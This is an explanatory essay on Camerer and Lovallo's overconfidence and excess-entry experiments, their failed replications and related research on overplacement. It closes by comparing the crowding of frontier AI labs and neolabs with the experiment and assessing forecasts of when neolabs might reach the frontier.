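# Camerer and Lovallo's experiments on overconfidence and excess entry, applied to the crowding of frontier AI labs

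## The 1999 experiments: design and results

Excess entry occurs when a market attracts more competitors than can, on average, make a profit. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the behavioural economist Colin Camerer and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo reported that people in laboratory experiments entered a competitive market more often when success depended on their own skill than when it depended on chance. The effect was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count. The paper has become a standard reference on why new businesses fail, with 825 citations on EconPapers by March 2025. Its argument may also apply to other fields with many confident founders, including frontier AI development.

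The puzzle behind the experiments comes from American manufacturing. On Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson's figures for 1963 to 1982, 61.5% of entrants had left the industry within five years (*Patterns of Firm Entry and Exit in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, 1988). Not all of these exits were bankruptcies, because the study counted as entrants both new firms and existing firms that opened a plant in a new industry or changed what an old plant made. Those existing firms could leave an industry just by changing their products again. Recent five-year survival is higher across the whole private sector. Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, reported that 51.6% of firms founded in March 2019 were still operating in March 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a ten-year survival rate of 34.7% for establishments born in 2013 (*34.7 percent of business establishments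 born in 2013 were still operating*, 2024).

Camerer and Lovallo considered three explanations for why so many new firms close. Some firms may enter to earn high profits briefly and leave when those profits end, so what looks like a failure was a short-lived success. Some founders may accept that they will probably lose because the few who succeed earn so much that the average return justifies the bet. Or the entrants may be making a mistake. Business statistics cannot easily separate these explanations, because all three lead to many exits.

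A manager with a blind spot enters because she underestimates how many others will enter, while an overconfident manager may predict that number correctly and enter anyway because she expects to beat her rivals. In *True Overconfidence, Revealed through Actions*, Cheung and Johnstone (2017) distinguish three meanings of "overconfidence": overplacement (believing that one ranks higher than one does), overestimation (believing that one's absolute performance is better than it is) and overprecision (being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate). The 1999 experiments concern overplacement. A person who overrates her own quiz score and everyone else's by the same amount has no extra reason to enter a contest that pays by rank.

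### The market entry game

Camerer and Lovallo adapted the market entry game, in which players decide at the same time whether to enter a market of announced capacity, and entrants earn less the more players enter. *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players* (Sundali, Rapoport and Seale, 1995) reports a version with 20 players and repeated trials. Every entrant in a trial earned the same amount, which fell linearly as the number of entrants rose.

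Although the players could not talk to one another and followed quite different policies, the total number of entrants quickly came into line with the capacity. Rapoport and colleagues found in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* (1998) that the differences between individuals did not fade with practice. The groups never settled into a fixed division between people who always entered and people who always stayed out, and only the averages resembled the theoretical equilibrium. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had tried an early version of the game, said this coordination looked like magic. In *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998), Erev and Rapoport suggested that trial-and-error learning could explain it. Groups of 12 converged quickly even when the players did not know the payoff rule, much as a simple model of such learning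 predicts.

People do not enter to excess in the plain game, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that excess entry is a common human error. But all entrants in that game earn the same, so nobody can enter out of an overconfident belief that she will do better than the rest. Camerer and Lovallo therefore ranked the entrants and made their earnings depend on rank.

### The design

They ran eight sessions of roughly 12 to 16 people, with 24 rounds in each. Every subject had a stake of $10. At the start of a round the experimenters announced the capacity *c*, which was 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the subjects decided simultaneously whether to enter. Anyone who stayed out kept the $10. The top *c* entrants divided $50 between them, with more for the higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, who later tried and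 failed to reproduce the main result, used the same prizes:

| Capacity | Prizes, from the top-ranked entrant down |
|---|---|
| 2 | $33, $17 |
| 4 | $20, $15, $10, $5 |
| 6 | $14, $12, $10, $7, $5, $2 |
| 8 | $11, $10, $8, $7, $6, $4, $3, $2 |

(The last row adds up to $51 because of rounding.)

Chance determined subjects' ranks in 12 of the rounds, and a test of skill determined them in the other 12. For the test, subjects in sessions 1 and 2 solved brain-teasers from a book, and subjects in sessions 3 to 8 took a trivia quiz on sports and current events. Half the sessions began with the random rounds and half with the skill rounds. Subjects learned nothing about their ranks until they had made all 24 decisions, so weak players could not discover that they were weak and stop entering.

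Recruitment differed too. Subjects in sessions 1 to 4 answered a general invitation to earn money in an experiment. The invitation for sessions 5 to 8 said that payoffs would depend on performance on sports and current-events trivia, and that people who were very good might earn a considerable sum. Subjects in these later sessions were therefore self-selected, meaning that they chose to take part because they thought they were skilled.

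Finally, each subject forecast in every round how many people would enter, and earned a little extra for a correct forecast.

The design's strength is that each participant faced the same prizes under both rules, and the only difference was whether she was betting on her own skill. A taste for gambling or for lottery-like payoffs should therefore have led her to enter the market about as often in the random rounds as in the skill rounds. There was also no short-lived boom to exploit.

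### When entry becomes excessive

Industry profit is the sum of all entrants' gains and losses in a round. If *E* people enter, and *E* is at least as large as *c*, the winners share $50 and the remaining *E* − *c* entrants lose $10 each:

industry profit = 50 − 10(*E* − *c*)

The entrants' total profit reaches zero when the number of entrants exceeds the market's capacity, *c*, by five. Suppose that players care only about the money they can expect on average (economists call this risk neutrality) and that each thinks every rank equally likely. If *c* + 3 people are about to enter, one more can join them and still expect a small gain, so the number will rise. At *c* + 4, the next person to join would expect to break even, and at *c* + 5, the people already in the market expect to break even. Nobody gains by changing her mind in either case, so both numbers are equilibria. With a capacity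 of 4, eight or nine people should enter. With a capacity of 8 and only 12 people in the room, the group makes $10 even if everybody enters.

Take a round with a capacity of 4 in which 12 people enter. Four of them share $50, the other eight lose $80 between them, and the group is down $30. Now look at it from one entrant's side. The average prize is $12.50. If that is what she would win by placing, and she loses $10 otherwise, she breaks even when

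*p* × 12.50 = (1 − *p*) × 10

which gives *p* = 10/22.5, or about 44%. Four places among 12 people make an average chance of 33%. If all 12 entrants believe that they have at least a 44% chance, their beliefs add up to more than five places, and there are four. So the beliefs cannot all be right, although the entry decisions alone do not reveal whose are wrong. (Someone who is thinking only of first prize, worth $20, needs just a one-in-three chance of winning it. But 12 people cannot each have a one-in-three chance of coming first.)

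### What the subjects did

Average industry profit per round came out as follows:

| Sessions | Random ranks | Skill ranks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | $16.87 | −$1.56 | $18.43 |
| 1 to 4, general invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 | $8.96 |
| 5 to 8, self-selected | $13.96 | −$13.13 | $27.09 |

Each entrant beyond capacity costs the group $10, so dividing these sums by $10 gives the number of extra entrants. Across all sessions, about 1.8 more people entered per round when they were betting on skill. The increase was about 0.9 among people who had answered the general invitation and 2.7 among the self-selected.

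The overall figure for the skill rounds, a loss of $1.56, is very close to the zero that risk-neutral players ought to reach, so by itself it shows hardly any excess entry. People stayed out of the random rounds more than the theory predicts for risk-neutral players, presumably because they disliked the risk. Camerer and Lovallo measured the gap between the two conditions, which shows that something about betting on skill overcame the caution the same people had when betting on chance. Entrants lost an appreciable amount of money on average only in the self-selected sessions, where the typical skill round drew about 6.3 people more than capacity, against an equilibrium of four or five.

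Subjects in the first four sessions still made money in the skill rounds, and their behaviour can be explained without assuming any error. A person with good reason to think she is good at trivia can expect to earn more from entering a skill round than a random one, so she may sensibly enter the first and stay out of the second. Cheung and Johnstone raise a similar, general objection that the value of entering depends on a person's beliefs about every rank she might get, and a yes-or-no choice cannot reveal all of those beliefs. They also point out that the equilibrium prediction assumes risk neutrality, which the random rounds give some reason to doubt.

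Their objection draws on an argument by the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra that most people can rationally think themselves better than average. Suppose that half of all drivers are good and never have accidents, and that one bad driver in five has had one. The 90% of drivers who have never had an accident should then each put their chance of being good at 5/9, so all of them can reasonably say that they are probably good. But if everyone reasons correctly, the average of these probabilities cannot exceed the true share of good drivers. Here it is exactly one half, because 90% of drivers put their chance at 5/9 and 10% put it at zero. Likewise, entrants who reason correctly about their chances and know how many rivals they will have cannot on average expect a gain from a market that on average makes a loss. The self-selected sessions are therefore much harder than the others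 to explain without assuming that entrants made errors, provided that they did know how many rivals they would have.

### Overconfidence or a blind spot

The forecasts deal with that condition. From each subject's forecast *F*, Camerer and Lovallo calculated the profit that she expected the *average* entrant to make:

expected average profit = (50 − 10(*F* − *c*)) / *F*

With a capacity of 4, a subject who forecasts 8 entrants expects the average entrant to gain $1.25, while one who forecasts 12 expects the average entrant to lose $2.50. A subject who enters after forecasting 8 may have misjudged how many others will enter. But if she enters after forecasting 12, she already expects the average entrant to lose money, so she must believe she will do better than most of them, unless she enjoys the gamble for its own sake. In that case, she should enter on the same terms in the rounds where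 rank is random.

To distinguish blind spots from overconfidence, Camerer and Lovallo looked only at the rounds each subject entered and compared the average profit she expected in random rounds with the average profit she expected in skill rounds. Blind spots would make expected profit higher in the skill rounds, because subjects would enter believing that others were staying out. Overconfidence would make it lower. Expected profit was lower in the skill rounds, which pointed to overconfidence. Subjects correctly forecast that these rounds would draw too many people for the average entrant to make money, but those who entered expected to profit themselves and assumed that others would take the losses.

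In a regression of the individual decisions, subjects were more likely to enter when they forecast a lower average profit, the opposite of what one would expect if forecasts guided entry. Camerer and Lovallo suggested that people who had already decided to enter took their own decision as a clue to what others would do, a false consensus effect, and so forecast many entrants. The forecasts would then partly reflect the subjects' decisions rather than only what they believed before they chose. But this effect should occur in both random and skill rounds, and the test compares the two, so most of the distortion should cancel out.

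### Problems with the data

The difference in profit between random and skill rounds has a *t*-statistic of 7.43 in absolute value, and the effect of self-selection on that difference has one of 4.08. Both would normally be very strong evidence, but these calculations treat the rounds as independent, and they are not, because one person who is sure she is very good at sports trivia can enter all 12 skill rounds of her session and be counted 12 times. A stricter analysis would treat each group of people as one observation, which leaves eight observations in total, four with self-selection and four without.

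The two sets of four sessions differed in more than recruitment. Danková and Servátka note that only sessions 1 and 2, both recruited by general invitation, included women. Those were also the only sessions that used brain-teasers instead of the quiz. Some of the difference between the two sets may therefore come from sex or from the task. Excluding sessions 1 and 2 leaves only two general-invitation sessions to compare with the other four.

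Danková and Servátka also found a fault in how the rounds were matched. The statistical test pairs a random round in one session with the corresponding skill round in another, which assumes that both groups face the same capacity in that round and the same sequence of capacities before it. Sessions 1 and 2 used different sequences, so their rounds do not correspond.

The published table of profits gives identical figures for session 2's random and skill rounds. All twelve pairs match, so a copying error seems likelier than coincidence. If the same figures went into the averages, session 2 contributed a gap of zero between random and skill profits to the general-invitation sessions, which made the self-selected sessions look more unusual than they were. Without session 2, the gap for sessions 1 to 4 would be about $12 rather than $9, still less than half the $27 for the self-selected sessions.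 The two skill-round averages, $10.83 and −$13.13, imply an overall average of −$1.15, but the paper gives −$1.56. A faulty row could cause that discrepancy, but so could an ordinary slip. Caltech's record of *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* lists the raw data among its files, which could settle the matter.

None of this does much to weaken the basic contrast between skill and chance, but the claim about self-selection is less well supported. The regression covers only the all-male sessions 3 to 8, and in its full version the term for self-selected subjects' extra entry in skill rounds is not statistically significant. The comparison of profits and the regression of decisions should agree if the effect is large and steady, but they agree only in part.

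### Reference group neglect

Camerer and Lovallo nevertheless centred their interpretation on the self-selected subjects. They proposed that these subjects showed reference group neglect, a failure to consider that their competitors had also chosen to compete because they thought they were skilled. For example, a man who knows more about sport than most of his friends might enter a sports quiz because he correctly believes he is above average. The other entrants have joined for the same reason, so his advantage over his friends is of little use against them, but he still bets as though it were.

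The same result may also have arisen because the invitation drew in people who overrate themselves more than most and would have entered too often against any opponents. Quiz scores would help to decide between the two explanations. If the volunteers knew more than the subjects from the general invitation, they faced a stronger field and neglected it. Otherwise, overconfidence alone is enough to explain their excess entry. Danková and Servátka point out that the 1999 paper does not report the scores.

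The idea draws on Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which argued that people tend to take an inside view, treating each decision as unique and forecasting from their own plans and scenarios while ignoring the record of similar cases. The outside view starts with that record and adjusts for what is special about the current case. Kahneman's favourite illustration, which he retold in McKinsey Quarterly, was a team he had led that was writing a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in about two years. One of them, Seymour Fox, knew of many comparable teams, and when Kahneman asked about them, he recalled that a large share had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. A few minutes earlier, Fox had made an optimistic estimate like everyone else, without connecting what he knew about those teams to his own project.

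The quiz subjects behaved much like Fox. They predicted that the market would be crowded and that entrants as a group would lose money, but they decided whether to enter by considering their own knowledge of sport.

Camerer and Lovallo also compared reference group neglect with the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the highest bid usually comes from the company whose geologists made the most optimistic estimate, so the winner tends to overpay. A careful bidder lowers her offer in advance, because winning would be evidence that she had guessed too high. A bidder who doesn't do this overlooks that, if she wins, everyone else thought the field was worth less. A quiz player who enters too often makes a similar mistake by overlooking that the other entrants also think they are good at quizzes.

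If people do neglect their reference group, three predictions follow outside the laboratory. Excess entry should be worse in trades where success seems to depend on the entrant's own talent than in trades where it depends mostly on luck. It should be worse still where the contest is advertised as one for the talented, because the advertising attracts stronger competitors without making any entrant more cautious. Camerer and Lovallo drew the third prediction themselves, about people who pass through a series of tournaments, as athletes do on the way from a school team to a professional league. Each victory moves the winner into a group made up entirely of winners, where her chances of coming out ahead are lower, so she ought to become less confident at every stage. On their account, she instead becomes more confident because she remembers her victories and forgets that her new opponents have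 also won theirs.

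## Later experiments: what was repeated and what was not

Six of the original eight sessions contained only men, so Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with both sexes in every session. They tested 118 people in New Zealand and then 112 in the Czech Republic, half of them women in each country. The New Zealand experiment kept the prizes (in New Zealand dollars), the quiz on sports and current events, and the wording of the special invitation, but replaced the brain-teasers with mazes. In the Czech experiment, seven men and seven women in each session competed at adding numbers, a task on which earlier research had found no difference between the sexes.

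| Average industry profit per round | 1999 | New Zealand | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranks | $16.87 | $29.27 | 235 crowns |
| Skill ranks | −$1.56 | $26.15 | 207 crowns |
| Gap, all sessions | $18.43 | $3.12 | 28 crowns |
| Gap, general invitation | $8.96 | $1.46 | 50 crowns |
| Gap, self-selected | $27.09 | $4.79 | 6 crowns |

(A losing entrant gave up 100 crowns in the Czech experiment, so 100 crowns there correspond to $10 in the others.)

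Skill rounds drew about 0.5 more entrants than random rounds in New Zealand and 0.3 more in the Czech Republic, compared with about 1.8 more in Camerer and Lovallo's 1999 paper. The difference was not statistically significant in either country (*p* = 0.193 and 0.192). Dropping the two maze sessions, whose rounds did not correspond, strengthened the New Zealand result only a little (*p* = 0.084). Neither experiment produced excess entry, since entrants as a group made money even in the skill rounds.

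A small effect probably remains. In 13 of the 16 sessions the group earned less in the skill rounds than in the random ones, in two it earned more, and in one it earned the same. If betting on skill made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred. But the effect is much smaller than in the original experiment. If each New Zealand session is treated as a single observation, the plausible range for the gap is about −$2 to $8 a round, well below the original $18.

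The claim about self-selection had less support. Neither experiment found a reliably larger gap among the self-selected, and in New Zealand they entered less often than people who had answered the general invitation. This was due to the women. Self-selected women entered in 27% of their decisions, compared with 43% for other women, while the figures for men were 48% and 45%. Danková and Servátka consider the women's caution rational, because self-selected women scored worse on the quiz than self-selected men. Their lower scores can explain only part of the caution, because the percentages include the random rounds, where knowing about sport didn't help, and the regression showed no evidence that the invitation affected the two kinds of round differently.

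Self-selected people also scored no better than the others in either country (*p* = 0.590 and 0.979). Reference group neglect occurs when entrants fail to account for self-selection having made their competitors stronger, and here the invitation did not attract stronger competitors.

Danková and Servátka ran no all-male sessions, so their results do not show what happens in all-male groups. The men in their mixed sessions are a poor substitute, since a man may bet differently on a sports quiz when half his rivals are women. Self-selected men entered slightly more often than other men in both experiments, though neither difference was significant at the 5% level. The original finding may therefore hold in all-male groups but not in mixed ones. Danková and Servátka also note that they ran their experiments in other countries about two decades later, and only with undergraduates, whereas two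 of the 1999 sessions used MBA students.

Later experiments did support one part of the original account, that players don't overlook how many others will enter. Their forecasts were again accurate, averaging 6.2 entrants in the New Zealand skill rounds, when 6.3 entered.

### Easy and hard contests

Whether people overplace themselves depends heavily on how hard the task is. On easy tasks most people think they are better than others, and on hard tasks most think they are worse, which psychologists call underplacement. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), attributed this pattern to people knowing more about their own performance than about anyone else's.

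Suppose that a student expects scores on a ten-question quiz to average 5. The quiz turns out to be easy and she gets 9. Her score is evidence that others did well too, but part of it may be due to her own knowledge or luck, so her best guess about another student lies between 5 and 9:

expected score of another student = *w* × 5 + (1 − *w*) × 9

Here *w* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than between quizzes. If *w* is one half, she expects the other student to have scored 7 and thinks she did 2 points better. If everyone in the class scored 9 and reasons as she does, they all believe they are 2 points ahead. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 1, they each expect the others to have scored 3 and believe they are 2 points behind.

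A student who has not yet seen her mark also shifts her estimate of her own score towards 5, but by less than her estimate of other students' scores, because she has some idea of how she did. So on an easy quiz she underestimates her own score but still overplaces herself. Overestimation and overplacement tend to occur on opposite kinds of task, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

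Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes each. After the easy quizzes, where the average score was 8.9 out of 10, students overplaced themselves by about half a point relative to a randomly chosen participant. After the hard ones, where the average was 0.7, they underplaced themselves by 1.4 points. The experiment was advertised with the phrase "Tons o' Trivia", which presumably attracted enthusiasts. Yet before each quiz the students expected, on average, to score the same as the other participant, which is further evidence against the idea that volunteers generally overplace themselves.

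Players in the New Zealand experiment averaged only about 12 out of 30 on the quiz, but they made all their entry decisions before seeing a question. The quiz's difficulty could therefore explain why the experiment failed only if players expected a hard quiz and were discouraged from entering.

Cain, Moore and Haran (2013), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, let people try the tasks before deciding where to compete. In their first experiment, 160 people took an easy and a hard quiz of maths and logic puzzles, then chose one to compete on. They competed in groups of 40, and each group had one prize per quiz. Those who chose the same quiz received lottery tickets according to their rank among themselves, and one ticket won the prize. For half of the people, the hard quiz had a $90 prize and the easy one a $45 prize, and for the other half the prizes were reversed.

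Of the 160 players, 107 chose the easy contest. Skill aside, two thirds of players should choose the contest with the larger prize, because twice the money can support twice as many competitors. When the easy contest had the larger prize, 70% chose it, close to that prediction. When it had the smaller prize, 64% still chose it, about twice as many as it could support. In that half of the experiment, players could expect to win an average of $1.76 in the easy contest and $6.21 in the hard one. Across the whole experiment, 74 of the 107 who chose the easy contest would have done better in the hard one, by an average of $2.41.

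Overestimation cannot explain why participants crowded into the easy contest, because they underestimated their scores on the easy quiz, averaging 6.96 when they thought they had averaged 5.86. They overestimated themselves only on the hard quiz, where they averaged 3.61 and thought they had averaged 4.60. Their choices followed how well they thought they had done relative to others. The first experiment gives only modest support for this distinction between relative and absolute confidence. Although only the estimate for relative confidence was statistically significant, both kinds of confidence predicted choices almost equally well.

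A second experiment separated them better. Another 160 people could choose either contest or a 10% chance of $15. The easy contest attracted 103 of them, and 81 of those would have done better in the hard one. People's relative confidence, but not their absolute confidence, predicted which contest they entered. Bolger, Pulford and Colman (2008), in *Market Entry Decisions*, had tested the overconfidence account on 96 people over 24 rounds. Cain and colleagues cite that paper for the opposite view, that entrants overestimate their absolute performance. The second experiment is hard to reconcile with that view, since people who chose the hard contest also thought they had scored higher on the easy quiz.

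Cain and colleagues then looked for the same pattern among real firms. They asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to run a successful business across 118 industries. They compared the answers with each industry's entry rate, the number of firms founded each year for every 10,000 existing ones. Industries that people thought they understood had higher entry rates, even after allowing for perceived barriers such as regulation and startup costs. There were large exceptions, though. Petroleum and coal products ranked among the hardest industries but had a higher entry rate than food stores, which ranked as the easiest.

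The comparison also has a more basic weakness, which is that it measures entry rather than excess entry. A high rate of entry may only mean that an industry has room for new firms. The people who rated the industries were not the ones who entered them, and they were not asked whether they could run a business better than others. Cain and colleagues acknowledge that the causation may be reversed, so that an industry looks easy because so many people start firms in it.

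Cain and colleagues use self-selection to explain how founders can be so confident if hard tasks make people underplace themselves. They cite a survey of almost 3,000 entrepreneurs in which 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more, and a third put it at 100%. In their account, most people who consider a hard task think they would be worse at it than others and stay out. The few who enter think they would be better, and a disproportionate number of them have overrated themselves. A field can therefore seem too hard to nearly everyone and still fill up with people who overplace themselves.

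Their own data show that this can happen but need not. In the second experiment, the 33 people who chose the hard contest estimated that their scores on that quiz were about 0.2 points above the average of all participants. Their scores were actually about 0.4 points above it. The discouraging effect of difficulty roughly cancelled the effect of self-selection. But the researchers asked people to compare themselves with everyone in their group, not with the others who had chosen the hard contest, so these figures do not rule out reference group neglect.

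### Attention to rivals

In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) proposed an explanation that does not depend on people overrating themselves. They studied founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm and decided against it, and participants in a market entry experiment. All three groups decided mainly by judging their own abilities and thought much less about how strong their rivals would be. On this account, people enter too often where they feel competent and too seldom where they do not. This fits the crowding of easy contests and is close to reference group neglect, but it does not require that people volunteer.

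In their second experiment, Cain and colleagues tested whether inattention to rivals fully explained the problem by having half the participants estimate everyone's scores and choices before making their own choice. This made no difference. Of those participants, 65% chose the easy contest, compared with 64% of the rest. Cain and colleagues concluded that entrants do consider their rivals but underestimate them. In their first experiment, people who spontaneously mentioned the expected amount of competition when explaining their choice had picked the more valuable contest 72% of the time, compared with 44% for everyone else. But these people may simply have been better strategists, and the second experiment gives little reason to think that a reminder would make others better strategists too.

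Experience has not helped much either. Cain and colleagues describe an experiment in which Moore and Cain (2007) gave players 12 rounds of full feedback, and too many people still entered the easy contests. Moore and Healy's students saw their own score, another participant's score and their percentile rank after every quiz, but still overplaced themselves on easy quizzes about as much at the end as at the beginning. Both groups got feedback far faster and more cheaply than a founder, who may start only one or two companies in a lifetime.

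Better information about particular rivals is more promising. Moore and Healy found that students who were more certain of the other participant's score overplaced themselves less on easy quizzes. This is only a correlation, but their theory predicts it, since a person who knows how well her rivals did does not need to guess.

### Choosing skill for its own sake

In the 1999 experiments, the random rounds controlled for attitudes to risk but not for attitudes to ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the odds themselves. If a player forecasts 12 entrants for 4 places, she knows that her chance of placing in a random round is one in three, but in a skill round she has to guess her chance. Suppose she also guesses one in three. If she prefers an uncertain bet on herself to a known chance of the same size, she will enter the skill round more readily without overrating herself.

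In *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry*, Gutierrez, Åstebro and Obloj (2020) manipulated their subjects' confidence and offered them entry into markets based on skill or on chance. Greater confidence increased entry only in the skill-based markets, but subjects also sought out the ambiguity of those markets whatever their level of confidence. Todesco's account of the research for Bocconi University, *For Love of Ambiguity Entrepreneurs Kiss Toads That Will Never Become Princes*, gives the number of subjects as 227 and quotes Gutierrez as attributing 36% of the difference in entry between the two kinds of market to the taste for ambiguity. If that share held for the 1999 experiments, about a third of the gap in entry between skill and random rounds would be due to the taste for ambiguity rather than to overconfidence.

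The two causes can also cancel out. In one experiment in *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* (2022), subjects underrated themselves but liked ambiguity, so their bets looked well judged. In the later version of that paper, *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior When Betting on Oneself* (2023), Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Gutierrez reported that people were more optimistic about their rank and liked ambiguity more on easy tasks than on hard ones. Some of the crowding of easy contests may therefore come from people liking ambiguity.

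Confidence still affects people's choices in its own right. In *Confidence and Career Choices*, Barron and Gravert (2019) experimentally raised people's confidence in their ability and found that they then more often chose pay that depended on ability. The link has also been found beyond students. *Overconfidence, Misjudgment, and Market Entry* (2019) reports that overconfidence again helped determine who entered in an experiment in Panama, whose subjects included full-time entrepreneurs, salespeople and members of criminal gangs.

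The most recent evidence on overplacement comes from a repetition of a 2005 experiment by Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini. They had groups vote on whether to give a bonus to the half who scored better on a test or let each person roll a die for an even chance of it. When the test was hard and the money real, only 39% voted for the test, which Hoelzl and Rustichini took as a sign of underplacement. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, ran this version online with German speakers and found the reverse, with 74% voting for the test over a lottery like the original one and 72% voting for it over a lottery with a fixed number of winners. Of all participants, 64% expected to beat their group's average.

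This does not overturn the finding that hard tasks discourage people, because Protte's test was easier than the original hard test. Protte had to replace the vocabulary test because participants could have looked up the answers. People got about 13 of the new test's 20 questions right, compared with about 7 on the original hard test and 16 on the easy one. The result does show that we should not generally expect underplacement when people bet real money on a moderately demanding task.

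Among people who expected to do no better than their group's average, 41% still voted for the test. When asked why, 17% of all test voters said they wanted the bonus to depend on their own performance rather than on luck, and 26% said that rewarding merit was right or fair. The wish for control could also have raised entry in the 1999 skill rounds. Fairness is less likely to have done so, because players in those rounds decided only for themselves, not for a group.

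Protte found no difference in general attitudes to ambiguity between people who voted for the test and people who voted for the lottery. Protte measured those attitudes with questions unrelated to skill, so this does not contradict Gutierrez and colleagues, whose subjects sought out ambiguity when the outcome depended on their own skill. In Protte's experiment, 75% of men voted for the test, compared with 63% of women, although the men scored no better on it. The all-male sessions of 1999 may therefore have exaggerated how readily a mixed group would bet on their own skill.

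## Frontier AI labs compared with the experiment

Frontier AI labs are organisations that build, or are trying to build, the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led the field in late 2026, according to *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on a widely used index of model ability, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). But GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a benchmark of economically valuable work described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

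Many neolabs trail these three. Neolabs are recent, heavily funded AI companies founded by researchers, usually from an established lab. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns stakes in many of them, counts more than 40 and estimates that they have raised $40 billion, of which only $15 billion went to those pursuing general intelligence.

Oren Etzioni's table for GeekWire supports the smaller figure. It lists twelve labs that had raised about $30 billion in total, but $16 billion of that went to Project Prometheus, a venture co-led by Jeff Bezos that aims to improve the manufacture of cars and spacecraft. The other eleven had raised a little over $13 billion. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) lists 86 AI labs, but it includes Anthropic and DeepMind as well as newcomers, and many of its entries specialise in fields such as biotech or voice. So perhaps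 a dozen neolabs, rather than 40 or 86, are competing for the same prize as the leaders.

Neolab founders come from very few places. Radical Ventures traces more than 40 of them to Google DeepMind, more than to the other three leading labs combined. Etzioni found that the founders of nearly every company in the table came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley or Stanford.

### When the neolabs might catch up

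The forecasting company FutureSearch has estimated when six neolabs will first have a frontier model. The company builds AI forecasters, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes as frontier models that a program leads through a long research process. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* gives the estimates, which appear to come from forecasters of this kind, and summarises the reasoning behind them. Its author began it in August 2026 and updated it that autumn.

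| Lab | Best-known founder | Money raised | Median date | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | $8 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | $4.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | over $2 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
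| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | $1.2 billion | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | $1 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

(The figure for Discovery Loop is newer than the forecasts. It comes from a Financial Times report listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page, which names Radical Ventures as the lead investor.)

The dates are late mainly because the neolabs have so little computing power. FutureSearch expects Thinking Machines to have the most of the six neolabs at the end of 2028, with about 0.9 gigawatts, while OpenAI is building towards 10 gigawatts.

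The intervals are so wide that the medians mean little on their own. The forecasts give each of the first three labs at least a 50% chance of reaching the frontier by January 2032, and each of the other three at least a 10% chance. Adding these probabilities gives an expected 1.8 or more successes among the six labs, which is better than the article's gloomy tone suggests.

The comparison depends on what counts as success. Here, a lab that releases models must have one in the top five on a recognised index, and a lab that keeps its models private qualifies if reporting and independent experts establish that it has a model of that class. Because the top five counts models rather than companies, two companies can fill it. On 27 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held all five places on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, so on that index even Google had no frontier model that day, though it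 was third three weeks later.

The article's author also has a stake in the answer. FutureSearch co-wrote the timelines behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI surpasses human ability within a few years. The author expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab has "anything serious", and someone who expects the leaders to accelerate will naturally expect newcomers to arrive late or never. However, FutureSearch gave the most conservative of the original *AI 2027* forecasts, so it has not always favoured short timelines.

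Founders and investors reply that the neolabs are not in the same competition as the leaders. Etzioni notes that every company in the table argues in some form that larger language models will not be enough to reach general intelligence. AMI Labs is building world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change rather than which word comes next. Ineffable Intelligence wants its systems to learn from their own experience instead of from human data. If LeCun is right that language models cannot reach human-level AI, a ranking of language models is a poor measure of his company, AMI Labs.

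This reply explains why AMI's founders need not worry about a late date, but it does little to answer the charge of overconfidence. Nearly every neolab has an unusual approach, so having one gives no lab an advantage over the others, just as knowing a lot about sport gave the quiz volunteers no advantage over each other. Variety does help an investor with shares in several labs, because it makes it more likely that at least one is right. Some labs may also differ less than they claim. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* remarks that AI labs often build such similar products that competition and collaboration blur.

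Some backers of neolabs are betting on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Dina (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that Noeri, a lab founded by Stanford professors, raised $110 million to build self-improving AI. This contradicts the conclusion of FutureSearch's author that anyone who backs a neolab must be betting against recursive self-improvement.

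### Places and prizes

Camerer and Lovallo told their subjects how many entrants could win, but nobody knows that number for frontier AI. Benaich's count suggests three places, while *The Warring States Period*, an essay on the economics of the leading labs, counts ten labs worldwide that operate at scale. If one lab gets far ahead through recursive self-improvement, there may be only one place.

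Even if we knew how many labs could profit, we couldn't tell whether too many had entered without also knowing the size of the prize. The experiment's $50 prize covered the losses of five entrants beyond capacity, and a larger prize would cover more.

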